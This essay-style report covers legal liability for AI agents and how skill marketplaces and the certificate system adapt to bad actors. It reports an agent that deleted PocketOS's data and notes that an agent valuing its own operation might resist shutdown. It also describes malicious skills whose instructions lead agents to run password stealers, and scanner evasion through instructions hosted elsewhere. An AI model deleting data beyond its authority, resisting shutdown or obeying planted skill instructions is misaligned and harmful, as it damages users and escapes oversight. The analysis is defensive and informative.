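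It is less certain that B's operator owes A the same duties. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that courts would impose a duty of loyalty on the developers and deployers of AI agents, because an agency relationship requires the principal to control the agent directly. They want Congress to create the duty by statute, starting with sectors such as finance and healthcare. The statute would require companies to disclose commercial ties that could influence an agent, and would bar them from steering users towards their own products against the users' interests. Until then, customers would be wise to get a written promise about conflicts of interest.

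### Nothing to lose

Penalties deter human agents because they have something to lose. Cheong and colleagues argue that the threat of liability can't make an AI agent honest, because it has no assets, no reputation of its own to protect and no freedom to forfeit. A human agent who commits fraud is personally liable to the victims, even if the principal authorised the work, but a court can't collect damages from an AI agent.

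Kolt warns that giving an agent something to lose, by training it to value money or its own continued operation, would backfire. An agent that wanted money for itself would have the same conflict of interest that agency law exists to control, and one that valued its own operation might resist being switched off.

The better reply is that the penalty can fall on a person or company, rather than the agent, that has money, reads court papers and can change the agent's instructions. This answers the objection completely when B's operator ordered the fraud, because the operator is then an ordinary fraudster who used software as a tool.

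Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody ordered the deception, because several companies shaped B's behaviour and each can blame another. Kolt suggests asking who was best able to prevent the harm and who has the resources to repair it. B's operator can see the agent's instructions and customers' complaints, while the model's developer can see the model's safety tests and has the money to act on them. A rule that made companies liable only for agents they closely control would be simpler, but it would reward operators for leaving their agents unsupervised. Agency law already addresses this by holding principals liable for carelessness in choosing, training or supervising an agent.

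A victim who has no access to the records may still find it too hard to prove who was careless. Cheong and colleagues suggest strict liability for certain kinds of harm, which would make fault irrelevant. They also suggest making the defendant prove its innocence when it controls the evidence, which would give operators that keep no records a good reason to start keeping them.

All of this assumes that A can find the operator. At present, an agent often logs in with its user's details, so to a bank or a shop it looks like the user. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that this leaves courts and regulators without a record of who was responsible. They propose credentials that would let the other party verify the user, the company that runs the agent, and the limits of the agent's authority. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would have providers register with a federal regulator and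 would direct a standards agency to develop such credentials. As of August 2026, the draft didn't require registered providers to use them.

A verified name is much more useful when it belongs to a solvent company than to a shell company with no money. Small losses are another obstacle, because a customer that has overpaid by $200 won't spend thousands on a lawyer, and 40 such customers may never discover one another. A public regulator can take on cases that aren't worth pursuing for any single victim.

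### The Federal Trade Commission

In the United States that regulator is mainly the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, a practice is deceptive if it involves a material statement or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. Unlike fraud, this doesn't require intent. The FTC could therefore act against a company whose agent misleads customers, and it wouldn't have to prove that the model or anyone else intended to mislead them.

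The FTC's past cases on AI mostly concerned false advertising, such as exaggerated claims about what a product could do. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) published, for public comment, a proposed policy statement on how the ban on deception applies to companies that market AI systems. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* explains that the statement concerns systems that pursue undisclosed objectives, ideological or otherwise, that users wouldn't reasonably expect. An agent that secretly favours its operator's own shop seems to fit that description, although the proposal focuses on the accuracy and objectivity of AI answers. A policy statement only explains how the FTC reads existing law.

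The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, addressed agents more directly in September. Bolt (2026) reports his view that human operators, not the tools, are accountable for "rogue" AI (*The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*). Brinsa (2026) takes this to mean that whoever designed the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence will be responsible (*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*).

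In practice these may be different companies. When an agent deleted PocketOS's data, PocketOS was running the agent, Cursor had built it, Anthropic had developed the model, and Railway had issued the access token. Ferguson's statement rules out blaming the software, but doesn't settle how to divide the blame among the four companies. His record suggests he is somewhat reluctant to pursue developers. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, recalls that in 2024 Ferguson opposed penalising a company for making a writing tool that other people could use to produce fake reviews.

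Zweifel-Keegan thinks that consumer protection law covers what a company's agents do, but that criminal hacking laws may be narrower. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House wants to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe, while experts warn that existing law may not cover rogue agents, which do harm nobody asked for. An operator that tells its agent to buy from a secret accomplice is in a much weaker legal position if someone finds the instruction.

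## How ecosystems adapt to bad actors

Windley expects a society of agents to adapt to bad actors over time. An ecosystem adapts when people respond to misconduct in a way that makes the same misconduct harder or less profitable next time. Railway, for example, recovered PocketOS's data and also added a 48-hour delay to deletions. Only the delay was adaptation, because it protects other customers, while the recovery helped only PocketOS.

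Adaptation happens at several levels, which differ in how fast they act and in who pays while the lesson sinks in.

| What changes | Usual speed | Who pays in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| One customer's memory | As soon as the customer notices a loss | Every other customer, one at a time |
| Warnings that customers and security firms share | Hours to weeks | Anyone cheated before the warning, or who never sees it |
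| A platform's rules | Days to months | The platform's users, and later its honest sellers |
| Technical standards and laws | Years | Everyone, including companies that never misbehaved |

Suppose a fraudster takes $50 from each of 20 new customers a day. If customers remember only their own losses, the fraudster can eventually take $50,000 from a market of 1,000 customers. If a warning reaches everyone after three days, the total loss is $3,000 from 60 customers. But the warning has to come from victims, who have already lost their money and gain little by reporting it. A platform's rules can protect customers who never read warnings, and laws can still apply to a fraudster who moves to another platform.

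Reid and colleagues find that the useful controls on the open internet rely on shared frameworks, public infrastructure and collective action. Customers there therefore depend most on these, the slowest kinds of adaptation.

### Entry and removal

A simple model shows what a platform gains by removing bad actors faster. If n fraudulent identities enter each day and each survives for d days, about n × d of them are active at any time. If each takes t dollars a day, the daily loss is

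n × d × t

Suppose an attacker creates five identities a day, and each takes $50 a day from customers until the platform removes it ten days later. Customers lose $2,500 a day. Removing each identity after two days reduces the loss to $500 a day. If the attacker responds by creating 25 identities a day, the loss returns to $2,500, and the platform has to find and remove five times as many identities.

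Whether the attacker responds this way depends on the cost of entry. An identity that survives for two days earns $100. If it costs $5 to create, the attacker can make $95 on each new one, but if it costs $120, the attacker loses $20 on each. When removal took ten days, each identity earned $500, so a $120 entry cost would not have deterred the attacker. Faster removal therefore needs to be combined with a higher entry cost, but it lets the platform keep that cost low enough for honest newcomers to afford.

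The model assumes that an identity earns the same amount every day, but a new listing may need time to find customers. If it earns $10 on its first day, $20 on its second and so on, it earns $550 in ten days but only $30 in two. The attacker would have to create identities more than 18 times as fast to make up for removal after two days instead of ten. A patient attacker can avoid this problem by attracting customers with an honest listing before making it dishonest.

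### Malware on ClawHub

Public libraries of skills provide the best record so far of adaptation among AI agents. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads to do a new kind of task. The agent gives these instructions roughly the same authority as its user's own prompt (The Hacker News, 2026), so a malicious skill can misuse whatever authority the user has delegated.

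Most of the evidence comes from security firms that sell protection, and alarming numbers help them sell it. Their basic findings are still credible because the libraries usually removed the skills the firms reported, but their totals deserve more caution.

ClawHub is the skill library for OpenClaw. OpenSourceMalware reports that a first wave of 28 malicious skills appeared on 27–29 January 2026 and a second wave of 386 in the following days. Koi (2026), a security firm, examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and judged 341 malicious, 335 of them from a single campaign. Most were disguised as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers or video summarisers, and came with instructions to install an extra program, which stole passwords.

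Publishing on ClawHub required only a GitHub account more than a week old, according to VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*. The article reports 1,184 malicious packages, many more than Koi does, perhaps because the two counts treat copies and deleted packages differently. It traces the packages to only 12 accounts, one of which published 677. If ClawHub had limited each new account to five skills, publishing all 1,184 would have taken 237 accounts.

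ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill marketplace, went from the first known attack to automatic screening in under two weeks. Secure Blink reports that on 2 or 3 February OpenClaw's creator added a way for users to report skills. On 4 February ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cybersecurity team, passed on a warning from researchers in *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026). Underhill's *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace* (2026) reported on 9 February that ClawHub had begun sending its skills to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service.

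Under the new rules, ClawHub approves skills that the scan finds harmless, attaches a warning to suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It rescans every active skill daily. OpenClaw warned that scanning was "not a silver bullet", because a harmful instruction in ordinary language may not resemble any known malware.

Koi's count of malicious skills had risen to 824 by 16 February, but ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share fell from about 12% to 8%. This is weak evidence that scanning worked, because the library had nearly quadrupled and Koi's later total included skills it had found before scanning began.

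Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub from February to May and found five harmful skills that the scans had not blocked. Two installed password stealers. Another security firm had publicly exposed a third skill in March, yet users could still download it in mid-May.

The other two skills were closer to fraud than to ordinary malware. One gave financial advice and told agents to use links that earned its publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommended products after users had installed the skill. Screening for password stealers does little against a skill whose publisher profits from biased advice. The second skill had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet to buy a new token. The operator would buy some of the token first, at the lowest price, and could later sell at the expense of outside buyers.

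ClawHub deleted all five skills and banned their publishers. Palo Alto Networks shared the findings with the other members of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that exchange warnings. On 1 June ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help screen its skills. Unit 42's five examples show that harmful skills got through, but not how many.

### Borrowed names and borrowed stars

In June, researchers found 23 plugins on ClawHub whose names began with "@openclaw" or "@clawhub", although unrelated accounts had published them. A user would naturally have taken them for official products. According to VPN Central's *23 ClawHub Plugins Used Official-Looking Scopes to Impersonate Trusted OpenClaw Tools*, the security firm Manifold Security found no malicious code in the versions it reviewed. A publisher could still add some in a later update.

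Researchers reported the plugins on 17 June, and ClawHub had removed them from its listings by 19 June. It also added a formal process for disputed names. Much of the adaptation, however, was enforcing a rule ClawHub already had. In May, OpenClaw's documentation stated that ClawHub would reject a package if the prefix of its name did not match its owner, but Underhill's *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (2026) reports that ClawHub had enforced this rule unevenly. ClawHub adapted before anyone is known to have lost anything.

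The same month, the security firm AIR demonstrated a weakness in the scans by publishing a web-design skill that sent agents to instructions on an outside website. Every scanner AIR tried passed the skill. AIR then replaced the instructions on the website with a command that sent AIR each user's email address and did nothing else. This did not change the skill package, which was all the scanners had examined.

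AIR also borrowed the reputation of a popular collection of skills on GitHub by persuading its maintainers to include AIR's own skill. The collection had about 36,000 stars, GitHub's mark of approval, and AIR's skill appeared to share them. The stars were genuine, but none of the people who gave them had been judging AIR's skill.

AIR says the skill reached roughly 26,000 agents. The Hacker News points out that nobody has confirmed that figure and that AIR is launching its own marketplace for skills. The scanners' weakness is better established, because the security firm Trail of Bits had got past several of the same scanners three weeks earlier.

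### Clones and surviving copies

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reported in August that an attacker had copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published them under a similar name. The copies were harmless when they appeared on skills.sh, a library run by the cloud company Vercel, on 5 July. The attacker waited until they had started to collect installations, then on 11 July added instructions that led agents to run a program for stealing passwords and access keys.

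The skills stayed among the most popular on the site for much of July. Their install counters totaled 1.7 million, but that total doesn't show how many victims there were, because the counters included repeat installations by the same user and Zenity Labs added together several skills that often came as a set.

The same attacker also published malicious packages on PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages. Security researchers spotted one in under two hours and another in under one hour. On skills.sh, the malicious versions had been available for three weeks when Zenity Labs noticed them on 1 August. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report. Nearly all of the delay on skills.sh was therefore in detection, so faster removal would have made little difference.

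Over the years, PyPI has attracted people who watch it for malware and publish what they find. That scrutiny did not automatically extend to a new kind of library, even though the attacker was the same. PyPI's advantage was also smaller than it appears from the two hours, since PyPI recorded downloads of the malicious packages until 26 July.

Zenity Labs also found hundreds of empty package names that attackers seemed to be holding for later use, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. An attacker with names in reserve can replace a banned listing almost at once. TechRadar adds that users still had to delete the malicious skills from their computers, because removing a listing does not uninstall the skill.

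Attackers were adapting too. In October, VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) described an analysis of 35,878 skills, some of which hid instructions from the people reviewing them.

AIR reported on a campaign that had spread fake "improved" versions of popular skills since July. The account that started it no longer existed, but AIR still found the malware in 487 public code repositories on 26 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026). Of these, 413 were forks, which are copies that GitHub users make of someone else's project. Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* adds that one fake was still listed on skills.sh after passing three security scans.

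The entry-and-removal model assumes that removing an identity ends its earnings. That assumption fails when copies of the skill survive, or when stolen passwords still work after the skill is gone. For software, the time to removal should run until the last working copy is gone and users have replaced their stolen passwords. None of these reports measures losses over time, so they show that the libraries changed their defences, but not that users became safer.

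### Certificate authorities

The web's certificate system is an older case with a clearer outcome. A certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates, and a browser accepts them only from authorities its maker trusts. A dishonest or careless authority can let an attacker impersonate any site on the web.

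In July 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, created a false certificate for Google's websites. Someone then used it to spy on people in Iran, exposing traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses. DigiNotar discovered the break-in that month but did not warn the public. The certificate came to light only in late August, seven weeks after the intruder made it, when an Iranian user asked about a browser warning. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days, and the company was bankrupt before the end of September.

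Removing DigiNotar punished one certificate authority but didn't make later false certificates easier to detect. Engineers at Google therefore designed public certificate logs and published the standard for them in 2013. Mittal's log of agents' test results is modeled on these logs. An authority submits each certificate to a log and gets back a signed receipt. The log combines the digital fingerprints of all its entries into a single fingerprint, which would change if anyone altered or deleted an old entry. Since 2018, Google's Chrome browser has refused new certificates without these receipts.

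Google also used the logs to catch a much larger offender, the certificate authority Symantec. In September 2015 Google found a certificate for its own domain that it had not requested, which Symantec had issued as a test only days earlier. Further investigations found more improper certificates, and in 2017 Google decided to stop trusting Symantec's certificates in stages. Chrome stopped accepting the last of the old ones in October 2018, after Symantec had sold its certificate business to a competitor.

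This is good evidence of adaptation, although the two cases are not strictly comparable because one was a break-in and the other an improper test. Three conditions favoured adaptation here, and skill libraries mostly lack them. Becoming a certificate authority requires audits and a long approval process, so an offender can't return the next day under another name. Every certificate has to appear in a public log. A handful of browser makers can enforce a ban almost everywhere.

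Even so, adaptation took years. Seven years passed between the DigiNotar attack and Chrome's requirement that every new certificate appear in a log. Chrome took three years to remove Symantec completely, partly because an immediate ban would have broken many honest websites. The owners of those sites still had to replace certificates they had obtained in good faith.

The makers of agent software could do what browsers do with certificates and refuse any skill whose exact contents are not in a public log. A log would have recorded the 11 July change to the cloned Paperclip skills as a new entry, which an automatic monitor could have flagged. It would not have recorded a change to AIR's outside website unless the rules also covered pages that a skill tells agents to read. It also would not identify bad intentions, just as a valid certificate does not show that a website treats its customers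 honestly.

### Amazon and Perplexity

Adaptation is harder when people disagree about who the bad actor is. Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, contains an agent that can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop there. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under laws against unauthorised access to computers, complaining that the agent did not identify itself and looked like a person using Chrome.

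According to Amazon's complaint, the company had already blocked Comet in August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got around the block. Perplexity replied that the agent acts for a customer, with the customer's permission, and should have the same access as the customer. It accused Amazon of wanting to keep shoppers where they would see Amazon's advertisements.

In March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out of customers' Amazon accounts, reasoning that Comet had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court suspended the order later that month. Both rulings were preliminary and did not settle which company is right in law. The court took four months to issue the order, which lasted only days, while the technical contest between the companies had moved in hours.

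Whether an agent should identify itself is a separate question from whether it needs permission, though the dispute combines them. Amazon has a strong case for identification. If a shopping agent starts placing wrong orders, a shop that can recognise it can block that agent alone, warn its maker or keep a record of its conduct. If the shop cannot tell agents from people, it has to tolerate the errors or impose checks on everyone.

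Perplexity's worry is also reasonable, because an agent that identifies itself is easy to exclude. Amazon offers its own shopping agents, so it has a motive to exclude even well-behaved competitors. If identification leads to a ban, agents' makers will keep hiding them. Zhang and Xu propose a form of certification that platforms would have to honour, which would remove much of the reason to hide.

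### What adaptation costs honest participants

Each of these defences also burdens people who have done nothing wrong. The $120 entry cost that stops the attacker would also stop a student who wants to publish a free skill. A refundable deposit would burden the student less, since locking up $120 for 90 days at 5% annual interest costs about $1.50. However, the attacker who cloned Paperclip's skills waited before making them malicious. A slightly more patient one could wait for the refund, so the platform would have to hold the deposit for as long as the skill remained available. Limiting how many skills a new account can publish would not affect most honest newcomers, but it only slows an attacker who can open many accounts.

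Even a fairly accurate scanner can block more honest skills than malicious ones. Suppose 200 of a library's 10,000 skills are malicious. A scanner that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will flag 180 malicious skills and 196 honest ones. Tightening the scanner after each attack will block more honest skills unless its accuracy also improves.

OpenClaw expected false alarms from the start, and its *Security + Moderation* describes how publishers can recover from them. Leaving suspicious skills available with a warning also reduces the harm to honest publishers, at some risk to users. Under a moderation hold, ClawHub may hide a publisher's existing skills or keep new ones hidden until someone reviews the case. OpenClaw can lift the hold once it confirms a mistake, but an honest publisher loses users while waiting. A competitor could exploit this by filing false reports, which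 is presumably why OpenClaw warns that it may act against the accounts of people who abuse the reporting system.

Successful adaptation also concentrates power. In June, ClawHub introduced a process that lets its staff decide whether to reserve, transfer, rename or hide a disputed name, according to OpenClaw. Someone has to settle such disputes, but a publisher that loses one may lose the name its users know it by. Browser makers have even more power over certificate authorities, and Google makes the most popular browser and also runs its own certificate authority.

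The certificate system limits this power partly through openness. Browser makers publish their requirements, and much of the argument over an authority's failures happens in public forums where the authority can reply. Bans usually come with notice. When Google decided in June 2024 to stop trusting new certificates from the authority Entrust, it gave several months' warning and continued to accept those already issued. A skill library can't give months of notice before blocking a skill that steals passwords, but it could hide a suspicious skill at once, publish the reason and let someone other than the original reviewer decide the appeal.
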